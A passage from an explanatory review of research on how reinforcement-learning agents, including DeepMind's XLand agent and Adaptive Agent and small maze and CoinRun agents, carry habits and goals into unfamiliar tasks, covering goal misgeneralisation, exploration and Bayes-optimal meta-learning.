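Avoidance may have helped even though the score stayed flat, because the opponents were improving too. Suppose the purple sphere earns 700 points against anyone, while the yellow sphere earns 700 against a novice but only 300 against an expert. An agent that switches to purple as its opponents improve will keep scoring 700, but without the switch its score would fall to 300. Consistent with this, the researchers found that early checkpoints, which did not avoid conflict, scored less and less against more experienced opponents. That evidence is inconclusive, because an early checkpoint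 is worse at everything and might have lost points whichever sphere it chose.

Later checkpoints may also have simply preferred purple spheres, or the side of the room where the purple sphere lay, without responding to conflict at all. The results would look the same, because the yellow sphere was always the contested one and all the episodes of this game, 1,000 for each match-up, took place in a single world. The agent never receives the other player's goal, so it would have to watch where the other player was heading to avoid a conflict knowingly. Swapping the colours and positions of the spheres would test whether the agent was just following a preference for a colour or location.

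Conflict avoidance is therefore the closest these experiments come to showing a habit that persists where it isn't useful, but the evidence is weak. Even if the agent was avoiding conflict for no gain, it lost nothing by doing so, because the two spheres were equally far away. In that respect the game is like the useless door, which a planner might also open. A stronger test would use a co-player that never moves and place the purple sphere further and further away. If the agent still walked past the yellow sphere to fetch the purple one, with nobody competing for either, its habit would be making it travel further for no benefit.

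The researchers also tried a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both do badly if both try to dominate. The agent's behaviour varied with its partner, so it was not simply cooperating by reflex. It dominated more against very early checkpoints, and cooperated more against a copy of itself as training went on. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner.

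The game's design makes the result harder to interpret, however. The cooperative option requires the other player to see a yellow pyramid, and the dominating options require it not to. A clumsy partner that wanders off without looking at the pyramid could therefore make the agent appear to dominate. The scoring also differs from the textbook game, in which dominating a partner who cooperates earns double. An XLand player can earn at most one point per step, so the researchers represented the double payoff by giving the player two ways to dominate instead of one.

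### Failures that reflect the training worlds

The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900 on the 42 hand-built tasks. It never scored on six of them.

| Task | What the agent had to do | What training probably lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Reach an object across a large gap in the floor | Places with no way out |
| Climb | Use objects to reach a higher floor | Floors with no route up |
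| Make follow, easy and hard versions | Lead a player that follows it to a particular floor | Practice at steering another player |
| Sheep herder | Make another player stand near certain objects | Practice at steering another player |
| Find cube with teaser | Find an indirect route to a cube that is in view | Nothing obvious |

The gap tasks are the most revealing. A chasm separates the agent from its target, and anything that falls in cannot get out. The agent should build a ramp across, but it falls in instead. Stooke and colleagues note that the training worlds had no inescapable regions, and that the agents seem to "assume that they cannot get trapped". Dropping to a lower floor in training could lose the agent time but never the whole episode, so the agent had no incentive to check for a way back. Its policy relied on there being a way back, and it acted the same way when there was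 none. The agent did score on a similar task with a narrower gap.

The agent may have fallen in out of habit, but a planner that wrongly believed every pit had an exit would also have jumped in. Repeated attempts could distinguish the two explanations. A planner that remembered being trapped should avoid the edge on its next attempt, while an agent acting from habit should keep falling in until further training changes the habit. The XLand agent could not be tested this way because it kept no memory between episodes.

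The climbing failures also make it less likely that the agent built the improvised ramp deliberately. The researchers report that the agent fails when it has to build several ramps to get up several floors. An agent that understood what the slab was for should be able to build another ramp on the next floor. If it instead relied on a thrown slab landing in the right place, it would succeed less often with each added floor. With a 20 per cent chance on each floor, for example, it would manage two floors only 4 per cent of the time. Repeated building also demands more memory and time, so the failures don't prove that the first ramp was luck.

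In the task where the other player tries to stay near the agent, the agent only has to walk to the target floor and wait. It cannot see the other player's goal, so it would first have to discover it by moving around and watching how the other player responds. It never tries this, although the same agent shuffles cubes for 40 seconds. This is probably because of the training filters, which would have removed most games of this kind as too hard if the agent did as badly on them in training as in the test set. The agent's habit of experimenting seems limited to things it could usually move in training, which is much narrower than a general habit of testing how the world responds.

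*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* warns against reading too much into these failures, since the tasks are very different from the training worlds. Its author expects that a slightly wider range of worlds, including some that required a ramp, would have fixed the climbing problem. That may well be right, but it supports the point that the agent's habits in a new world depend heavily on what its training worlds had in common.

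### Half an hour of further training

The researchers then tested how quickly the agent could learn tasks like these. They trained it on individual hand-built tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes, or one two-thousandth of the final generation's training. They compared its score after this training with its zero-shot score and with the score of a new agent trained from scratch for the same half hour.

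| Agent | Average score, as a share of the 900-point upper bound |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million further steps | 77% |

The true shares of the best possible score are higher, because reaching the objects takes time and no player can earn all 900 points. The agents trained from scratch failed on most of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues also report that further training improved the XLand agent's score by 340 per cent on average. Since the overall score only doubled, a few tasks with very low starting scores must account for much of that figure. The chosen tasks were also harder than usual for the agent, which scored 65 per cent of the upper bound across the full hand-built set.

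After half an hour of further training, the agent could reliably lead the other player to the target floor in the easier following task. The network was therefore able to learn this behaviour and needed only some reward for steering another player. This fits the idea that the agent failed earlier because its original training lacked the behaviour.

The comparison shows that XLand training is a very good starting point, but not which part of it helps. An agent that starts from scratch cannot yet walk, aim its beam or make sense of an image, so it would struggle in half an hour even if exploratory habits didn't help. A fairer comparison would start from an agent that had mastered movement and vision in a narrow set of games. Further training could also test whether the old habits last. If the agent kept seeking out other players after millions of steps on a task where they did not matter, that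 would be much stronger evidence of a persistent habit than any of the videos.

### What people made of it in 2021

The results started an argument about how general the agent was. In *DeepMind*, the post that opened the LessWrong thread, Kokotajlo called the agent "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI". GPT-1 was a small early language model whose successors became far more capable, so the comparison implied that larger networks and longer training would also make agents far more capable. The explainer on the training method took a similar view of scaling but rated the agent itself as probably much stupider than a mouse.

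The sceptic who thought the agent was trying things at random also objected that the laws of physics were the same in every world, and that the goal language was limited to simple combinations of true and false statements. Kokotajlo replied that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws. He offered to bet that a network ten times the size, trained for ten times as long, would handle a richer goal language reasonably well. The sceptic answered that the point of the work was learning new tasks from little data, so anything repeated "a zillion times" in training should not count. People are born with intuitions about space and movement, but a Bronze Age blacksmith still had to learn how metals behave.

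Shah, in *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021), made the disagreement more precise by proposing a rule as a rough first approximation. An agent will cope with new values of a task feature if that feature varied widely in training, but not if it never varied. For example, an agent that has walked only to yellow pyramids can specialise in yellow, while one that has walked to pyramids of many colours has to learn something more general. He cited as evidence an earlier hide-and-seek project, whose agents trained with a single kind of objective in less varied worlds and could not be adapted quickly to new tasks.

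Shah's rule accounts for most of the agent's record on the hand-built tasks. The agent handled new goals, layouts and object positions well, and these had varied enormously in training. It fell into a pit with no exit, and whether pits had exits had never varied. The improvised ramp is harder for the rule to explain, because every training world had a route to every floor in the playable area, yet the agent sometimes reached a higher floor without one. A habit of moving objects when stuck could explain this without any understanding of ramps, since it could form in worlds with ramps and happen to work in a world without them.

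## The Adaptive Agent: learning to experiment over a few attempts

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, plays the same task several times in a row. Unlike the XLand agent, it remembers its earlier attempts and observes the reward it just earned. If one approach earns nothing, AdA can therefore try another on the next attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how DeepMind trained the agent and how well it adapts.

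### Rules the player has to discover

XLand 2.0 keeps the worlds and coloured objects of the first version and adds *production rules*. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple pyramid when they touch. If the list is empty, the original objects just disappear. Goals are simpler than before, each consisting of a single relation, such as "hold a black cube", or its negation. They are difficult because the object in the goal usually does not exist yet, so the player has to make it.

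The task generator picks a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It adds as many as ten distractor objects and some *dead-end* rules, which use up objects, sometimes essential ones, and produce nothing useful. Then it hides part of this information at random. The player may know only that a rule exists, or may see the rule with an object or the relation blanked out.

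In the first XLand, an agent that shuffled objects around when it was stuck could usually shuffle them again. In XLand 2.0, bringing the wrong pair of objects together can lead to a dead end, where the task is impossible for the rest of the attempt. The researchers included dead ends to discourage the agent from experimenting by triggering every rule it could.

### Exploration as part of the rewarded policy

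A *trial* is one attempt at a task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. An episode now consists of trials at the same task, between one and six during training. After each trial the world returns to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces, but the agent keeps its memory until a new episode begins.

Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*, because reinforcement learning is shaping a policy that itself learns. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise the expected reward over all k trials of an episode:

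J(θ) = E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ]

Here Rᵢ is the reward in trial i, with later rewards discounted, and the expectation is over the whole training distribution. The policy bases each action on what it has observed since the first trial. The weights stay fixed during testing, so any improvement between trials must come from memory. This is *few-shot adaptation*, which language models also show when they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

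Suppose AdA brings two objects together in trial 1, but they vanish and it earns no reward. If AdA remembers this and earns a reward in trial 2 by trying a different pair, the training algorithm credits that reward to earlier actions too, including the failed experiment. Over many tasks, AdA becomes more likely both to run such experiments and to use their results. It learned to do this without a bonus for exploring.

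One of DeepMind's probe tasks shows how much memory helps. Only one of three spheres creates the goal object when held, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Without memory, the player has a 1/3 chance of success on every trial. Remembering the results of earlier trials raises that chance to 2/3 on the second trial and 1 on the third.

### Three attempts at Wrong Pair Disappears

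In the probe task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but the world does not start with one. Two hidden rules govern three objects, A, B and C. If A touches B, they turn into a black cube. If C touches B, both vanish, and the player loses an object they need. The layout has one-way drops and limited visibility, so even fetching the right objects takes some skill.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* shows one run of three trials. In the first, AdA hits the dead end and scores 0. In the second, after 20 seconds of experience, it makes the cube and scores 13. In the third, it carries out its solution more efficiently and scores 16.

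This run is weak evidence by itself, because an agent with no memory that chose between the two pairs at random would fail once and then succeed twice in one run out of eight. The averages are more convincing. The researchers repeated every task 50 times for each number of trials, and AdA's average score in the final trial of Wrong Pair Disappears rose as they gave it more trials. With eight trials, it scored close to a copy that had trained further on the probe tasks.

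The researchers call the early trials "hypothesis-driven exploration", but an agent that simply repeated whatever earned reward and dropped whatever did not would behave much the same way in this task. When the researchers trained agents on up to 24 trials per episode and lengthened their memory to match, the agents kept improving through episodes of more than half an hour. This result counts against the simplest version of that rule, in which the agent looks back only one trial. The researchers conclude that AdA combines information from many trials.

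### When is a test worth a trial?

An agent with no way to score loses no points by exploring, but once it knows a method that works, it gives up the points that method would have earned. Suppose AdA has a method worth 6 points per trial and could spend one whole trial testing an unknown combination of objects. The test trial earns nothing, but with probability 1/4 it reveals a method worth 14 points per trial. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the old method. After the test, the agent can expect ¼ × 14 + ¾ × 6 = 8 points per trial.

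| Trials left | Keep the known method | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 0 + 1 × 8 = 8 |
| 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 0 + 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 8 | 8 × 6 = 48 | 0 + 7 × 8 = 56 |

The test is worth doing with eight trials left, but not with two. In general, a test with probability p of raising the score per trial from S to G is worth a trial when (n − 1) · p · (G − S) > S, where n is the number of trials left.

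AdA receives the number of remaining trials as an input, so it could do this calculation, but apparently it doesn't. On the generated test tasks, its first-trial scores were almost identical whether the episode had one trial or eight. An agent that gave up early points to explore would have scored lower at the start of the longer episodes. The researchers say this may be the best policy for these tasks, or it may reflect a limitation of the training.

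The discount makes the second explanation plausible. Training discounted reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, including across the boundary between trials. A point earned one trial later was therefore worth about 0.47 of a point now with the shortest possible trials, and about 0.05 with the longest. Even with the shortest, all later trials together counted for less than 0.9 times as much as the current one, however many there were. The test in the table is only worthwhile if they count for more than 3 times as much. So AdA would have learned to skip the test, even with eight trials left.

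A control agent trained identically to AdA, except that every episode had a single trial, scored as well as AdA on the first attempt. This also suggests that training on repeated trials taught AdA to use what it had found, rather than to explore more at the start.

### How close does training come to an ideal learner?

A *Bayes-optimal* agent is a mathematical ideal for this kind of behaviour. It starts with beliefs that match how often each kind of task occurs in training, and updates them by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. It always takes the action with the highest expected return over the rest of the episode, so it explores only when it expects exploring to improve that return. Earlier theoretical work had argued that memory-based meta-training pushes a network towards this ideal.

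*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on 14 tasks simple enough to compute the ideal behavior exactly. Ten involved predicting the next item in a random sequence. The other four were "two-armed bandits", in which the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In the simplest bandit, the ideal player needs only a tally of wins and losses on each machine. After training on 20-step episodes, small recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal player.

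The researchers also examined the networks' memory by fitting a translation between it and the ideal player's tallies, then comparing the choices that followed from each. Translating the memory into tallies preserved the network's choices well. Translating tallies into memory worked less well, probably because the network stores details it does not need, such as the order of heads and tails. In the bandit tasks, the match in behaviour is better evidence than the match in memory, because untrained networks often matched the tallies about as closely as trained ones. Even a random network retains some information about everything it has received.

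Mikulik and colleagues state that their result requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that converges on it. AdA had still not converged after about five weeks of training, including a week for its teacher, so we can infer from the theory which way training pushed it, but not how far it got.

"Optimal" also means optimal for the training distribution. In the fetching example, the ideal learner would try the door first even in a house where that is useless, as would an agent with a habit, but it would give up on doors once the evidence was against them. How quickly an agent drops a behaviour in response to evidence is therefore a better test for a habit than whether the behaviour appears at all.

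### Results on held-out tasks

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks and 30 single-player probe tasks. The generated tasks used world layouts and combinations of goal and rules that were absent from training, but they came from the same generator, so they belong to the milder grades of "unseen". They are still more informative than the 2021 test set because the player often has to try the rules to learn them, so doing well in later trials depends on what it learned in earlier ones.

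A score of 1 means the agent did as well as a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. The figures below come from the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

| Measure on the 1,000 generated tasks | With one trial | In the last of 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

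AdA earned some reward on 88 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, and more trials improved its score on over 80 per cent of them. The tests ran to thirteen trials, more than twice as many as it ever had in training. AdA's score is measured against a reference agent that is itself a version of AdA with extra training. This is a weakness, because a wasteful habit that survived the extra training would lower both agents' scores and go undetected.

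On the probe tasks, the researchers compared AdA with 100 human players who had first completed 23 practice tasks. Each person played a given probe task with only one number of trials, because they would have remembered it in later episodes. Both AdA and the humans improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. Some players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is about the rate of improvement. It also doesn't account for AdA's training, which lasted 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play.

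A second version of AdA, trained partly with a partner that shared its goal, improved on almost 90 per cent of its cooperative test tasks. For instance, pairs of copies learned to hand objects over a wall. These pairs did far better than AdA paired with a partner that acted at random, which the researchers take as a sign that the copies divide the work.

The researchers also varied the ingredients of the method:

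- **Memory type.** A plain recurrent network, which squeezes the past into one state of fixed size, failed to adapt. *Attention*, which lets the network look back at stored records of particular moments, made adaptation possible. A Transformer, the attention-based design behind modern language models, did best.
- **Curriculum.** Selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than drawing them at random. The best method kept returning to tasks where the agent still mispredicted its reward in the *last* trial. Errors in earlier trials are normal for an agent that is exploring.
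- **Network size.** Scores rose as the Transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, especially with many trials. With total computation held equal, though, the best size was about 57 million.
- **Memory length.** Extending the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps helped, even in five-trial episodes that never exceeded 1,500 steps.
- **Task pool.** Agents that drew on 25 billion tasks beat agents that drew on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks.

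The variety of worlds seemed to matter as well as the number of tasks. When every task took place in an empty room, performance began to fall once networks exceeded 42 million parameters, but in varied worlds it kept improving up to at least 75 million. The two sets of agents had learned from different teachers, so the worlds may not explain the whole difference. These experiments measured scores, which could rise through better navigation as well as better experimenting.

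### The Spacer Tool failure

In the Spacer Tool task, the player must bring two objects close together, but lifting either object or touching it with the player's body destroys it. The solution is to push them together with another object. Human players did this, but AdA did not. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, situations that require using one object as a tool to move another are extremely rare in XLand.

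A reasonable explanation is that such tasks were rare in training. They contributed almost nothing to AdA's reward, so training gave it little reason to try pushing one object with another when lifting fails. People have years of experience with sticks and brooms. The improvised ramp that Stooke and colleagues described also looked like tool use, but that agent could throw objects around until one landed well, whereas in this task a careless touch ruins the trial.

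Lack of exposure may not be the only reason AdA failed at Spacer Tool. The copy of AdA that trained on the probe tasks themselves also failed, and AdA still failed after an expert human showed it the solution. Further training can only strengthen successes that the agent first reaches by chance, and an agent that always reaches for the objects may never succeed.

AdA and its further-trained copy also failed at a task called Transform to Transport. There, too, lifting or touching the objects destroys them, but the player can solve the task without a tool by using ordinary production rules to turn one object into something safe to carry, moving it, and turning it back. Both tasks may be hard because the player must avoid handling the objects named in the goal, while nearly all of its training rewarded picking things up.

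### Is the exploring a habit?

AdA mostly seems to stop experimenting when there is nothing left to find out, which it would not do if it explored out of habit. Across many probe tasks, the researchers saw the same pattern as in Wrong Pair Disappears: AdA experimented first, then refined a solution once it found one. They also built four "Same Signature" tasks that look identical at the start, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules, but differ enough that no fixed routine could suit all four. One requires bringing together two objects of the same colour, another requires triggering all three rules, and in another two of the three rules are dead ends.

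Demonstrations come closer to a direct test, because they put the answer in the agent's memory before it acts. A further-trained copy of AdA played the first trial while AdA received the observations, and AdA then took over. In the colour-matching task, AdA tried out different objects when it had no demonstration, but after seeing one it triggered the correct rule at once and got a perfect score. When the solution involved three or more rules, AdA tended to retain only some of the steps and went on exploring. That isn't good evidence of a habit, because AdA still had to find the steps it had forgotten.

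Tasks where exploring is plainly pointless would give better evidence, and the researchers built some. In Don't Act, the player earns reward from the first step, and lifting or touching either of the two objects destroys it and ends the reward. Reward in XLand never exceeds one point per step, so an agent that can see it is already earning reward has nothing to gain by experimenting. Don't Peek works the same way, except that looking at an object destroys it, so the best strategy is to stare at the sky. An agent that handles objects out of habit should destroy one in the first trial of Don't Act and keep doing so in later trials, while an agent that responds to evidence should do so at most once. The paper plots AdA's scores on both tasks but does not discuss them, and scores alone can't show whether a touch was deliberate or accidental.

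Irreversible Production, which has several dead ends, also comes in two versions, one that hides all the rules and one that shows them. When the rules are visible, every dead end the agent triggers is a needless experiment or a slip. Comparing the number of dead ends triggered in the two versions would measure the habit fairly directly, but the researchers report only scores for these tasks.

AdA may have had some practice at leaving things alone. DeepMind tried two methods of selecting tasks, one of which accepts tasks on which the agent does worse than a player that never moves. This method therefore keeps some tasks that the agent spoils by acting, which the XLand agent's filters discarded. But the main version of AdA used the other method, which has no such provision.

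The most habit-like behaviour the researchers report is a failure to explore. In one navigation task, the goal is a yellow cube, which the player sees at the start but loses sight of before having to choose between two paths. The yellow cube is on the right and a black cube is on the left. The videos published with *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* show AdA taking the left path for several trials and earning nothing, which the researchers describe as common but not universal. AdA does better in an otherwise identical task where the goal is the black cube. The researchers suspect that training biased it towards black cubes or towards objects on its left.

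An ideal learner might also start with a preference for the left, but a trial or two without reward should be enough to make it try the only other path. AdA kept going left, but after one demonstration of the right-hand path, it reliably went to the yellow cube. In this task, at least, AdA made better use of a success it had been shown than of its own repeated failures.

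## Controlled experiments on what small agents carry into new environments

Researchers who work with small mazes and platform games can test which habits different sets of training tasks produce. They choose exactly what an agent trains on, change one thing, train another agent, and count what each does in situations that training never covered. DeepMind did not repeatedly train its agents on deliberately varied sets of tasks in this way. One kind of maze agent trains in about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor, so hundreds of runs are practical. However, these small agents are much simpler than DeepMind's, and most have no memory.

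### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. The player starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

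A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), compared such an agent with a script that only moves and jumps to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the script in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than what training rewarded. "Goal" has a looser meaning here than in the fetching example. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the behaviour be consistent with some goal, not that the network represent or desire one, so a habit of running right qualifies.

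The agent's skill transferred because obstacles differed from level to level, and it earned reward only by responding to what was on the screen. The coin was always in the same position, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward in every training level. Training on reward therefore could not separate the two policies, and the network learned whichever was easier, which Langosco and colleagues think was moving right. The XLand agent's falls into inescapable pits have a similar explanation, since every pit in its training had a way out.

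The researchers also tested what the agent was heading for. Its network has a second output, the *critic*, which predicts future reward much like the XLand agent's value estimate. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent that planned by its predicted reward would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The result better fits a habit of moving right, although the policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions and could contain other predictions.

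### How much variety corrects the target?

Training on 100,000 different levels did not prevent the failure, because the coin's position did not vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, they varied the cheese's position within an area around the corner and gradually enlarged that area. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. A few levels with the target anywhere may therefore help more than many levels with the target near its usual place, though the two results come from different games.

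Having 2% of training levels distinguish the intended target from the misleading one is not always enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) built three grid mazes and varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Maze | Usual training level | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
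|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | The cheese is in the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | The cheese and a dish are in the same place | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | There are few keys and many chests | About 10% |

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 levels, and finding it is worth 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the mouse may be left with this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that training can end with such a policy but not that a network will learn one.

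The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the best achievable return minus the agent's own. The corner-running mouse has zero regret in the usual levels and a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on the levels that expose its mistake. The strongest version of the method, which used the best possible score for each level, still performed well in all three mazes when distinguishing levels were initially as rare as 1 in 100,000.

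A version that estimated the best score from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent had rarely scored well on the distinguishing levels, so this version underestimated how much the agent could improve on them. XLand's filter for removing tasks that are too hard has a similar weakness, because it would have removed any task the agent always failed because of a habit.

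### Means that outlast their usefulness

Keys and Chests also tests instrumental behaviour. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In the version by Langosco and colleagues, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent routinely detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return.

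Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This looks like a habitual response to a cue, but the agent had no memory, so it could not have noticed that its attempts were failing, whatever caused them. The researchers describe these detours but do not count them.

Shah and colleagues did measure such a behaviour. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point for colliding with a monster, unless it has picked up a shield, in which case the collision destroys the monster. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had partly adjusted, since its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when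 monsters were around. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

In another of their examples, the behaviour was harmful. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, it could learn the order efficiently by following an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses. It would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1 by doing nothing.

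This resembles the door the agent loses points for opening. An agent that planned with those losses in mind should have stopped following its partner after a few wrong visits, as long as it could recognize that a partner might be wrong. The result is good evidence against flexible planning, but it doesn't show whether following had become a habit or something the agent valued for its own sake.

### Training on one target, then another

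Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier training affects what an agent learns later. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents each trained on a different object for 3 million steps. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, each on a different second object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Further agents trained with an irrelevant extra object in the maze, called a *distractor*, which brought the total to 298.

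To test the agents, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no training goal had, and ran 100 episodes per pair. The tests totalled more than 8 million episodes.

They then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is:

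P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Here V_A and V_B are the scores. An object that scores 200 points more than another should win about 76 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent. A habit of approaching certain colours and shapes, some more strongly than others, would produce equally consistent scores, so this doesn't show that the agents were planning.

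Some features of the training object influenced later choices much more than others. Shape generally mattered more than colour, as earlier research on this type of network would suggest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

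Agents also kept preferences for earlier targets. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new shape than it would have without the first stage. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone later played with the light.

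### A simple model of how preferences build up

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until the object's value reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1, all feature values start at 0, and all features have the same learning rate.

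| Training history | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the first row, nothing in the second stage lowers the values of blue and diamond, so they persist. In the second row, red is already worth 0.5 when training on the red cross begins, so red and cross each gain half of the remaining 0.5. The third row reverses the order, which swaps the final values of diamond and cross.

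In the full model, the hidden values w after a training stage are approximately:

w = w₀ + [ (1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ

Here w₀ contains the feature values before the stage, φ lists the features of the training object, and 1/τ is the target value. The matrix S describes how fast each feature's value changes and how much training on one feature changes the values of others. The numerator is the gap between the object's current value and the target. If we start from zero and use the S that Brown and Young fitted to their data, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the value to the cross shape and one third to red. For a red diamond, red gets slightly more than half.

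The fitted model picked the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of cases, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage reached 77.3 per cent, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that used both stages and ignored their order reached 87.1 per cent. The order effects are real, but they account for little of the overall variation.

### What the maze experiments can establish

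This design has clear advantages over DeepMind's studies. Brown and Young know each agent's full training history, can compare agents whose histories differ in one feature, and report counts instead of selected episodes. Their networks have 4.8 million weights, at least as many as the XLand agent's is estimated to have. However, their agents trained for at most 6 million steps, compared with 200 billion for the XLand agent, and learned nothing as complex as improvising a ramp.

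The maze agents also had no instructions to follow, so they had to store their target in their weights, which may make old preferences more likely to persist. The XLand agent received its goal as an input and readily switched goals when researchers changed that input.

The evidence for persistence is also limited because, in the two-stage runs without distractors, the first object was usually absent from the second stage, so the agent never lost reward by approaching it. These runs show that a preference can survive when it goes unused, but not that it would survive correction. The objects were also goals in themselves rather than means to a goal, so the experiment shows how an attraction to blue diamonds spreads to other objects, but not whether a habit of searching or checking would spread in the same way.

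Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. This matters because the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) show in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the seed, then offered each a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, but others preferred the gem.

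This was mostly because the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, and which one an agent learned to use was arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare exceptions, such as one competent agent in 512 with a strong preference that none of the others shared. Brown and Young argue that the symmetries among their many training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is a reasonable defence of their averages, but a much weaker one of their examples of individual agents.

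### Behaviour in richer worlds

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid where an agent sees only a 9-by-11 area at a time and must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. In new arenas, with their weights fixed, the agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches they had found. They favoured patches where they had seen more food and avoided those where they had met more predators.

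This is good evidence that the agents used what they had learned about each arena, although every arena posed the same task. They still explored somewhat after they began returning to known patches. This exploration could be a leftover habit, but it also helped them find safer routes.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the agents were planning, because the network's internal activity predicted their position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. However, an agent that follows a regular route out of habit would also have a predictable future position. The prediction worked only when the researchers also trained the network to output its current position, so reward alone did not produce this internal record of location.

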